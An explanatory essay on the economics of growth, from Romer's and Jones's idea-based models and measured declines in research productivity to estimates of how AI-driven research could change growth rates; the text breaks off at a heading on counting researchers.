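# Economic growth from human ideas to AI-driven research, and the two-thousand-year record

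## Growth rates, ideas and the question AI raises

Economic growth is the rise in the goods and services that people produce. Ideas-based growth theory attributes the long-run part of that rise to discoveries that everyone can use, such as vaccines, better seeds and computer programs. Until recently, only people made such discoveries. AI systems have now begun to do research too, and economists disagree about whether output will keep growing at its familiar pace or much faster. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because history contains precedents for both.

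The United States provides a precedent for steady growth. Its income per person rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 by 2014, in constant dollars. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, describes this as remarkably steady growth of about 2% a year. The rate varied a little, averaging 1.76% a year up to 1929 and 2.23% from then to 2007. Income per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was already passing its old peak. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived between 1870 and 2014. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* suggests that the economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%.

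The historical evidence for acceleration covers a longer period but is much less precise. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) estimates that world output grew by 0.01% a year between the years 1 and 1000, by 0.32% between 1500 and 1820, and by 3.05% between 1973 and 2001. The early figures involve a good deal of conjecture, but a simple calculation shows that growth must once have been far slower than it is now. Maddison puts American income per person in 1870 at $2,445, in 1990 dollars. If income had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been below $400 before about 1780, the level Maddison took as bare subsistence (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), and under a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000.

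Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compared the two trends. In the world series he used, the annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Extending that pattern gives 30% growth within a few decades, while extending the American trend gives 2% a year until 2100. Davidson gave some weight to both, but more to the American trend for the near future because its data are newer and better. That is a reasonable starting point, but choosing between the two trends requires an explanation of what produces growth.

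### What the numbers measure

Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the total value added from producing goods and services in a country or region each year. A bakery, for example, adds the value of its bread minus the value of the flour it bought, which avoids counting the flour twice. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. To compare distant years and countries, statisticians adjust for inflation and differences in living costs by converting local prices into international dollars. One international dollar buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in a chosen year.

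Total output is population multiplied by output per person, the usual rough measure of living standards. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* reports that world population rose 22-fold over the past millennium and output per person 13-fold, so total output rose nearly 300-fold (22 × 13 = 286).

Total output is population times output per person, so its growth rate is very nearly the sum of their two growth rates. Between 1870 and 1913, in Maddison's tables, world population grew by 0.80% a year and output per person by 1.30%. These add up to 2.10%, and total output grew by 2.11%. The difference of 0.01 percentage points arises because the extra people also had the extra income (1.0080 × 1.0130 = 1.0211). Adding the rates works well when they are this small, but the error grows as they rise. Growth of 10% and 20% combines to 32%, not 30%.

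The American series tracks output per person, while the world series tracks total output. Part of the old acceleration in world output was faster population growth. World output grew 0.32% a year between 1500 and 1820, of which population accounted for 0.27 points and output per person for 0.05. But the conflict remains when both sides use output per person, because its growth also accelerated, although the acceleration later faded. Jones reports that output per person in Western Europe and the United States together grew 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006.

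### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. Because growth compounds, small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in the quantity over time. The doubling time is often easier to grasp than the rate. At 0.1% a year, output doubles in 693 years. At 2% it takes 35 years, at 10% a little over seven, and at 30% about two years and eight months. Dividing 70 by the rate gives nearly the same answers, though this "rule of 70" somewhat underestimates the doubling time at high rates.

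Over 25 years, an economy growing at 0.1% a year becomes 2.5% larger, and one growing at 2% becomes 1.6 times as large. At 10% it becomes 11 times as large, and at 30% about 700 times. Published expectations for AI cover much of this range. The scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) include a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 7% to world output over ten years, or less than 0.7 percentage points a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as gross world product growing by at least 30% a year.

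Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, whether high or low, so the doubling time never changes. It is superexponential when the rate itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks. Roodman finds this pattern in the long record of the world economy, which on average doubled faster as it grew larger. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas it grew by about 14% over the whole first millennium, on Maddison's estimates.

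Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth. In the simplest case, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The three imaginary economies in the table all start with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 2% a year, compounding continuously. The growth rate at each date is in brackets.

| Year | Exponential (rate stays at 2%) | Superexponential (rate rises 0.1 points a year) | Hyperbolic (rate proportional to output) |
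|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 25 | 165 (2%) | 225 (4.5%) | 200 (4%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 495 (6%) | 500 (10%) |
| 45 | 246 (2%) | 677 (6.5%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 885 (6.9%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 949 (7%) | infinite |

The hyperbolic economy takes 25 years to double for the first time, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years because those intervals add up to exactly 50. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call this a "Type II growth explosion" and point out that basic physics rules it out, as it does endless exponential growth. In their "Type I" explosion, as in the middle column, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. A hyperbolic curve can still describe an economy's path for a while, until land, energy or something else runs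 short.

The table also shows that the level of output can reveal little about which curve an economy is on. After forty years the superexponential and hyperbolic economies have almost the same output, but ten years later the hyperbolic economy's output is no longer finite. "Superexponential" also differs from "explosive" in Davidson's sense. The superexponential economy's growth rate rises for fifty years without passing 7%, while an economy growing at a fixed 35% would be explosive but only exponential.

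### People, machines and ideas

Economists describe how an economy turns inputs into output with a production function. A common version is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each unit of combined capital and labour. The exponent α is capital's share of income, historically about one third in developed countries.

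If the number of machines doubles while the workforce and A stay the same, output rises by only 26% when α is one third. Doubling output would take eight times as many machines, because each additional machine adds less when the workers are already busy with the ones they have. Doubling both machines and workers does double output, but it is shared among twice as many people, so output per person doesn't change. Doubling A doubles output with the same people and machines. Sustained growth in living standards therefore has to come mainly from A.

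In models of this kind, A stands for the stock of useful ideas. This is a simplification, because in practice statisticians calculate TFP as the growth left over after accounting for capital and labour. Jones splits TFP into knowledge and everything else that affects productivity, such as how well an economy allocates its resources, and recalls an old label for TFP, the "measure of our ignorance". US output per hour in private business grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. TFP accounted for 2.0 points of that, including the contribution of extra machines that higher productivity made possible. Better education and other changes in the workforce added 0.3 points.

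Economists call ideas nonrival because many people can use the same idea at once without using it up, whereas a machine such as a computer is rival because two people can't type on it at the same time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) illustrates the difference with office work. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be invented only once for all of them to run the same code.

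A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical factory next door and hiring an identical workforce, without inventing the product again. Since doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, doubling ideas as well must more than double it. In the equation above, doubling K, L and A multiplies output by four. Paul Romer built this argument into growth theory in 1990 and later received a Nobel Prize for the work. Machines raise income per person only if there are more of them per worker, but income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, because one more good idea can raise everyone's income however many people there are.

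### How far machines can stand in for people

The effect of adding more machines depends on how well they can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which its use rises relative to the other.

Trammell and Korinek use shoes to illustrate the lower extreme. A shop with 100 left shoes and 10 right shoes can sell only ten pairs, even if it receives a thousand more left shoes. Customers won't substitute left shoes for right ones at any price, so σ is zero. Two brands of identical nails are at the opposite extreme. Builders buy whichever brand is cheaper, so σ is infinite.

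Most inputs fall somewhere between. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 machines, which count equally and together produce 100 units of output. If the number of machines rises tenfold and the workforce stays fixed, output stays at 100 when machines and workers are like left and right shoes. It rises to 182 with σ at 0.5, to 316 with σ at 1, and to 550 with perfect substitutes. At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 200 however many machines are added, because the fixed workforce limits it. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, though each extra machine adds less than the one before. With perfect substitutes, each new machine adds as much as the last, so machines that build machines can drive growth without more workers.

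Each input is essential when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, but not when it is above 1. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as placing the elasticity between capital and labour at or below 1 today. Much of the dispute about future growth is over whether AI would raise it above 1. The same arithmetic applies to the tasks within a job or a research project.

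### Three questions

Capital alone could not have sustained growth at 2% a year for so long; it also took new ideas. In Jones's account, ideas come from people searching for them, and steady growth has needed a steadily growing number of searchers. That claim rests on the idea production function, the equation linking research effort and existing ideas to the growth of A.

To explain why growth accelerated over the centuries before that, Davidson favours a feedback loop in which ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Any such account must also explain why growth then stopped accelerating.

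If machines did the research, the number of people would no longer limit the number of researchers, and the old loop could start again with AI systems in place of the extra people. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. But AI research is only one field, and better AI models do not necessarily increase economic output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects "weak links", the essential tasks that improve slowly, to delay the gains. He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more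 productive.

Much of the disagreement among experts is about this last step, from capable machines to a larger economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traces the differences between expert forecasts mainly to beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less to beliefs about how quickly AI will improve.

Economists study the steady 2% growth rate using productivity statistics and counts of researchers, and the acceleration before it using reconstructions of output and population since the year 1. Nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines do most of the research, so the evidence on how such an economy would grow consists of growth models, simulations, forecasts and any early signs in current data.

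## Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

In the best-known early model of idea-driven growth, which Romer (1990) described in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a fixed number of researchers keeps living standards rising at a constant rate forever. Data soon contradicted this result, but the corrected model changes only one equation, so it is easiest to understand by starting with the original.

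Romer's example of a nonrival idea is the design of a computer's hard disk. A company that doubles its factories and workers can reuse the design and sell twice the storage. If it also doubles the time it spends on the design, it sells three times the original amount in Romer's example. Economists call this increasing returns.

Because of increasing returns, if competition drove the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales would pay for the factory and its workers but not for the engineers. Firms therefore do research only when a patent or a secret lets them charge more than that cost. A patent protects only the product, so other inventors can still read the patent and learn from it. Each new design therefore adds to what later researchers know.

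With A for the stock of ideas and S for research effort, Romer's equation for new ideas is

growth of A = δ · S

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are. (Romer measured S by researchers' education and training, not by their number.) Suppose a team adds two designs a year to a stock of 100. By the time the stock reaches 200, the same team adds four a year, because it has twice as much to draw on. Growth stays at 2% without a single extra researcher. In Romer's view an engineer today achieves more than an equally educated engineer of a century ago, thanks to a hundred years of solved problems.

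The result holds only if research productivity rises in exact proportion to A, and Romer acknowledged that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He wrote that whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question, and he saw no sign of it in recent history.

### Research effort rose fivefold and growth did not

Romer's equation implies that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate, so the growth rate would keep rising as long as the research workforce kept growing. This awkward consequence was easy to miss because Romer held the population fixed.

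Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested this against the historical data. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Romer's equation implies that productivity growth should also have risen about fivefold, for example from 2% a year to 10%, but it showed no upward trend. Japan more than tripled its research workforce between 1965 and 1987, and its productivity growth fell. Because ideas cross borders, a single country may be the wrong test, but the equation also fails for France, Germany, Japan and the United States combined, because research effort rose steeply in all four.

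Jones also showed that American growth had changed little over a longer period. Someone in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to income per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have guessed slightly too high, but within about 5% of the actual figure. Because growth varies so much from year to year, these data are consistent with the average rate having roughly doubled between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but they rule out anything like a fivefold rise.

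### The formula for steady growth

Jones proposed a repair in a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). He kept most of Romer's model and loosened the equation for ideas. In its general form, the idea production function is

growth of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (parallelisation) measures how much adding researchers increases the flow of ideas at any one time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. Below 1, doubling them less than doubles progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Romer's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

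A positive β does not have to mean that old discoveries get in the way of new ones. Between 0 and 1, they still help researchers, only less than Romer assumed. Above 1, they are a hindrance on balance, and even the same absolute gain takes more work than it used to. (Papers that write φ instead of β mean 1 − β by it.)

The condition for steady growth follows in four steps.

1. Steady growth means that the left side of the equation, the growth of A, stays constant. The right side must then stay constant too.
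2. Since δ is fixed, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so that the two cancel.
3. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. S^λ therefore grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A.
4. Setting the two equal and dividing by β gives

growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

The economy also tends towards this rate on its own. If A is growing faster than this, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort expands, and growth slows. If A is growing more slowly, research effort outpaces the rising difficulty, and growth picks up.

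If λ = 1 and β = 3, which is roughly what Jones infers for the American economy as a whole, and research effort grows by 4% a year, then A grows by 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33% a year. Effort doubles about every 17 years, during which A rises by 26%. Since 1.26 cubed is 2, a further 1% improvement then takes twice as much effort as it did 17 years earlier. Effort has also doubled, so A keeps growing at the same rate. In Romer's version, where β is 0, the same growth in effort would raise the growth rate of A from 1.33% to almost 10% within fifty years.

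If the growth of research effort halves to 2% a year, the steady growth rate also halves, to 0.67%, but the economy approaches it slowly. Growth is still 1% after 20 years and 0.8% after 50. If research effort stopped growing altogether, growth would fall to half its initial rate in 25 years and a quarter in 75, and continue towards zero. The same research effort would keep raising A, but by a smaller percentage each year.

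A milder slowdown of this kind has already happened. In OECD figures used by Jones, American research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% from 2003 to 2018. For the OECD countries together, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. China's expansion made up for most of the difference, though it is unclear how much Chinese research in those years was advancing the frontier and how much was catching up with it. This matters because the formula covers the whole group of countries that share ideas, so a small country such as Luxembourg can grow by using ideas from elsewhere.

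Steady growth is not guaranteed even when the formula has a solution. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which old knowledge becomes obsolete and a large stock of knowledge can make new discoveries much harder. If the second effect is strong enough, innovation can swing between busy and barren periods instead of settling down. Le Van and colleagues chose parameter values to show that this could happen, and do not claim that any actual economy has them.

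### Why policy changes the level of income

Economists call models with a positive β semi-endogenous. In these models, growth comes from research that people choose to do, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the basic model takes as given. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as a rising share of people take up research. But that share can't exceed 100%, so the number of researchers can't outgrow the population indefinitely.

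Suppose a government permanently doubles the share of the population in research, in the economy with λ = 1, β = 3 and effort growing at 4% a year. The growth rate of A jumps from 1.33% to 2.67%. But ideas now get harder to find at a faster rate, while the research workforce, after its one-off jump, goes back to growing at 4%. Half of the extra growth disappears within about ten years, and the rate eventually returns to 1.33%. A ends up permanently 26% higher than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect, to distinguish it from a permanent change in the growth rate.

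A level effect can be large, and it can take a very long time to arrive. Jones calculated that an economy growing at 2% would take 14 years to get halfway back to a steady rate of 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. In the second case, the boost would last so long that no government could tell it from a permanent one.

Better education does not remove this limit either. Twenty years of schooling may make a researcher two or three times as productive as someone with none, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, will be no more productive than the last. For rising skill to replace growth in the number of researchers, a child whose parents have twice the skills would have to learn twice as much from each hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

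### Second-wave models and how to test them

Economists who had taken up growth theory to find out which policies raise growth disliked the conclusion about policy. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young offered a different reason why more researchers had not meant faster growth, and several others built on it. Their models are called "second-wave" or "Schumpeterian", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In the standard version, as in Romer's model, ideas for improving any one product get no harder to find, but the number of products rises with the population. Inventors need a product of their own to profit from, so more inventors means more kinds of product, and research effort spreads across them.

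If 1,000 researchers work on 100 product lines, each line has ten. When the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 lines, and each line still has ten. Every product improves at the same rate, so the economy grows at the same rate too, apart from some extra growth from the wider choice of goods. Growth continues even if the population stays constant. If a subsidy raises the share of people in research by half, each line gets 15 researchers and growth is permanently faster.

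Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that these models work only if the number of product lines grows exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, researchers per line increase and growth accelerates, which is the result the models were meant to avoid. If it grows faster, researchers per line fall until improvement within lines dies away, and long-run growth depends on population growth after all. The models also need Romer's exact proportionality to hold within each line, so they rely on two coincidences, one more than Romer's model.

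Steady growth requires research effort to keep growing in a semi-endogenous model, but only a steady share of the economy's resources to go into research in a second-wave model. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, found that the growth rate of the research workforce had fallen more than threefold since 1953, both in the United States and in the five large economies they studied, with no dramatic fall in American productivity growth. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of American GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000. This evidence favours the second-wave models, because in a semi-endogenous model with β near 3, a good part of the resulting slowdown should have been visible by 2000.

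Later data weaken the case. American growth has been slower since about 2003, as a semi-endogenous model would predict. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023) used data from 1953 to 2018 and found evidence against the widely used models in which policy sets long-run growth. The data supported semi-endogenous models, among others. Official counts of researchers are also an unreliable basis for either conclusion, because they leave out much of the work of developing new products, such as starting a firm.

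Evidence from policy also makes it hard to tell a permanent effect on growth from a long-lasting one. *R&D Policy and Schumpeterian Growth* used data on American manufacturing and found that tax credits for research had long-lasting effects on growth, while subsidies had only short-run effects. The paper concludes that this, on balance, favours the second wave. But a semi-endogenous model with a low β would also produce a long-lasting effect.

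Looking at single products is more informative. For computer chips and several crops, research effort had to rise steeply just to keep progress going, whereas the standard second-wave model predicts that a constant number of researchers per product would keep that product improving at a constant rate. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) accept this finding in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* and rebuild the second-wave model around it. In their version, improvements to a product do run out, and then a new product with more room for improvement replaces it. For example, makers of film cameras refined them until there was little left to refine, and then digital cameras introduced sensors and software that could be improved.

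The rebuilt model assumes that each new product starts at a quality proportional to the current average. Population growth then matters very little, though without this assumption the model becomes semi-endogenous again. Aghion and colleagues chose parameters that reproduce American growth of 2% a year, then cut population growth from 1% to zero. Long-run growth of income per person fell only to 1.78%, whereas in a semi-endogenous model it would eventually fall to zero. They offer the figure as an illustration, and it can't count as a test because they chose the parameters to produce 2% growth.

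A more recent objection to second-wave models is that they imply enormous waste. If growth has failed to accelerate because research is spread over too many products, a country could grow much faster by concentrating its researchers on a few. Philip Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, finds this implausible because any government, or even a large firm, could have tried it at any time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates the supposed waste. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting the variety of goods back to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in income. The models can avoid this implication by assuming, as Young did, that extra researchers on one product add almost nothing, but the paper calls that assumption empirically questionable.

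I think an implication like this should count heavily against a theory, and that together with the evidence from single products, it favors the semi-endogenous account, though not conclusively. Trammell guesses that harder ideas explain most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher.

### Where American growth came from

The American labour force grows by about 1% a year. In the semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and β = 3, that implies long-run growth in income per person of 0.33% a year, but the actual rate has been about 2% a year since 1950.

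Jones attributes the gap to the slow level effects described above. Several factors that can rise only so far were rising throughout the period. He divides the 2% roughly as follows.

| Source of growth since 1950 | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives in school |
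| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 | Gains end once the allocation is as good as it can be |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Continues only while the population grows |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Capital contributes nothing in this accounting because the stock of machines and buildings grew in step with output. Every source of growth in the table is temporary except population growth, which contributes 0.33 of the 2 percentage points. Jones puts that share at about a fifth, though it is nearer a sixth.

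Some of these figures are more certain than others. Americans born in the 1970s got almost 14 years of schooling, compared with about seven for those born in the 1880s, and each extra year raises a worker's output by about 5 to 7%. The share of the population in work rose from around 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took jobs. The 0.3 points for better allocation rest largely on one estimate of the gains from reduced discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones calls the number very uncertain.

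The split between growth from a rising research share and growth from population is partly an assumption. After subtracting everything else, Jones is left with one percentage point of growth from new ideas. He assumes that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises A by a third of 1%, the ratio given by λ = 1 and β = 3. Labour force growth of 1% a year then accounts for 0.33 points, and he attributes the other 0.67 to the rising share of workers in research. If the ratio were a half, each would contribute 0.5 points. The research share did rise, tripling between 1950 and 1993 to a little over three quarters of 1% of American workers (Jones 2002).

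If the temporary sources of growth all ran out, growth would fall from 2% a year to about 0.3%. Education has levelled off, with recent generations of Americans getting no more schooling than their parents. The number of researchers can still grow a great deal. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and many people who could have done research never had the chance. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan put together. Jones calculates that a sevenfold increase in the world's researchers would eventually raise incomes by 91%, and that half of that gain, spread over a century, could add 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. This boost would be temporary, because it is another level effect, but it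 could continue beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive.

### What a shrinking population implies

In many countries the more pressing problem is that population growth may end. Without migration, a population holds steady in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each. Between 2015 and 2020 the average was 1.7 across high-income countries, 1.7 in China, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Deaths already outnumbered births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain.

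A constant population and a shrinking one lead to different futures in these models. Suppose A is growing by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, and the number of researchers stops growing. Growth in A then slows, but A still rises without limit. It is 59% higher after a century and about three times as high after a thousand years.

Now let the number of researchers fall by 1% a year instead. Over the whole of the future they will put in only as many years of work as today's researchers would in a single century. All the ideas still to come are therefore worth what a constant workforce would find in a hundred years. A rises towards a level 59% above today's and never passes it. The general formula for the ceiling, when researchers decline at a rate η, is

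highest A = today's A × (1 + β × today's growth of A ÷ (λ × η))^(1/β)

Romer's equation also has a ceiling. With β at 0, the same decline stops A at 2.7 times its present level, because researchers' total working time is finite even if ideas never get harder to find.

Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. Whether it happens depends on a small difference in average family size, such as 2.2 children versus 1.9. Research by machines could prevent the stagnation, whereas moving more people into research would only delay it, because the share of people in research has a limit and the population would keep falling.

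## Measurements of how hard new ideas are to find

If machines multiplied the number of researchers, β would determine how soon harder problems offset the extra effort. Many models of AI and growth take their values of β from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) or from later work that uses a similar method.

The method follows a ratio called research productivity over time:

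research productivity = growth of A ÷ S

Suppose 1,000 researchers once kept a technology improving by 10% a year, and the same 10% now takes 5,000. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has then fallen by four fifths. Under Romer's equation, this ratio would stay constant.

Many records show what companies and governments spent on a particular technology, but few show how many people worked on it. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If those graduates earn $50,000 a year, $100 million of spending counts as 2,000 "effective researchers".

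### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling about every two years of the number of transistors on a computer chip. This growth rate, about 35% a year compounded continuously, held from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort from the research budgets of more than 35 companies, as their 2019 online appendix explains. They counted the whole budget of a specialist such as Intel, but only part of the budget of a conglomerate such as IBM, based on semiconductors' share of its patents. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s.

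American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues counted research on these crops in two ways, first including only work on improving the plants and then adding work on protecting them from pests and other threats. Research productivity fell in seven of the eight resulting series. It rose only for cotton on the broader count, by 1.3% a year.

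"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured progress against cancer and heart disease by the years of life saved as death rates fell, and research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year when effort was measured by publications and by 5.7% when it was measured by trials, although it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Research effort on new drugs rose ninefold from 1970, and by 2007 each researcher was producing only an eleventh as many approved drugs. Productivity then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was a fifth of its 1970 level.

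For the whole American economy, progress is the growth of TFP, and effort is investment in research, software and other intellectual property. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

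| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn (plants only; with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | −9.9%; −6.2% | 7.2; 4.5 |
| Soybeans (same two counts) | 1969–2009 | −7.3%; −4.4% | 6.3; 3.8 |
| Wheat (same two counts) | 1969–2009 | −6.1%; −3.3% | 6.8; 3.7 |
| Cotton (same two counts) | 1969–2009 | −3.4%; +1.3% | 2.5; −0.9 |
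| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| All cancers (publications; trials) | 1975–2006 | −0.6%; −5.7% | – |
| Heart disease (publications; trials) | 1968–2011 | −3.7%; −7.2% | – |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 |

Case studies may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded companies, using sales growth to measure progress. Among 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research productivity fell by 11% a year, and it rose in only 12% of the firms. This evidence is weaker because a firm's sales can slow for many reasons unrelated to its research. The main sample also left out decades in which sales shrank, though counting them as 1% growth hardly changed the result.

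### From falling productivity to β

With λ at 1, the idea production function makes research productivity equal to δ · A^(−β). It therefore falls at β times the growth rate of A, and rearranging gives

β = annual fall in research productivity ÷ annual growth of A

For chips, dividing the 6.8% annual fall in research productivity by the 35% annual growth in chip density gives a β of about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year and TFP grows by about 1.5%, so β is a little over 3. Bloom and colleagues estimated 3.4 in their 2017 draft and 3.1 in the published version, which Jones rounds to 3. β can't be calculated from the medical studies because they measure progress in years of life or numbers of drugs, not as a percentage growth rate.

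Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips because they have improved so much more. With β at 0.2, each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the next doubling takes about 15% more researchers to keep the same pace. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and 15% compounded 21 times is roughly the 18-fold increase in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found. For the whole economy, β is 3.1, so after TFP doubles once, keeping the same growth rate takes 8.6 times as many researchers. But TFP has doubled far fewer times, so the total increase in research effort has been similar.

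Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip companies expanded research so quickly because computing is useful almost everywhere. The extra research used up the easier improvements sooner, which lowered research productivity. A fall in research productivity is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how hard a field is.

Comparisons between fields also depend on the measure of progress chosen for each. Counting transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area would give growth of 17.5% a year and a β of 0.4 for the same history. A model that uses the β of 0.2 therefore has to measure chip progress by the whole-area count.

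### Estimates for software

Software is the field that matters most for whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement, and its β is harder to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Stockfish, a free chess program with an unusually complete public record. Its developers play new versions against old ones and publish the gain in Elo points, the standard rating of chess strength, as well as the gain from running the program on a faster computer.

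Together, these records let the researchers convert playing strength into efficiency. If a new version gains as many points as the old version would gain on a computer twice as fast, the software has become twice as efficient. Changes to the program go through a public testing system, which also provides a record of research effort. The researchers use this data to estimate how the growth of efficiency depends on effort and on the efficiency already achieved. Their estimates imply a β above zero, so a fixed group of developers would make slower and slower percentage gains. They warn that such estimates can be highly uncertain, and that simply dividing one growth rate by another gives only a rough guide. Chess programming is also a narrow task with a clear score, which makes it easy to study but possibly unrepresentative.

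*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates λ ÷ β, which it calls the return to research, for AI itself. It uses the steady-growth formula, dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. Here A is algorithmic efficiency, so A triples if a new training method reaches the same capability with a third of the computing power.

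Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. Research effort is harder to define because AI companies employ people and also run experiments on computers. They average the growth of each input, weighted by its share of research spending. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the researchers assume that effort also triples. The return is then 1, and if λ is 1, β is also 1.

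This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Published estimates of the annual gain in efficiency range from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process. If effort still triples each year, β would be 1.2 at the low estimate and 0.5 at the high one. The estimate of effort is just as uncertain, because companies don't publish how much computing their AI systems use while helping with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work already makes up much of total research effort, effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and β is higher.

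They also cite Ho and Whitfill (2025) on a problem that better records of spending would not solve. If researchers can make little progress without more experiments, adding researchers, human or AI, without adding computing power would achieve less than the historical ratio suggests. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

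### Counting researchers

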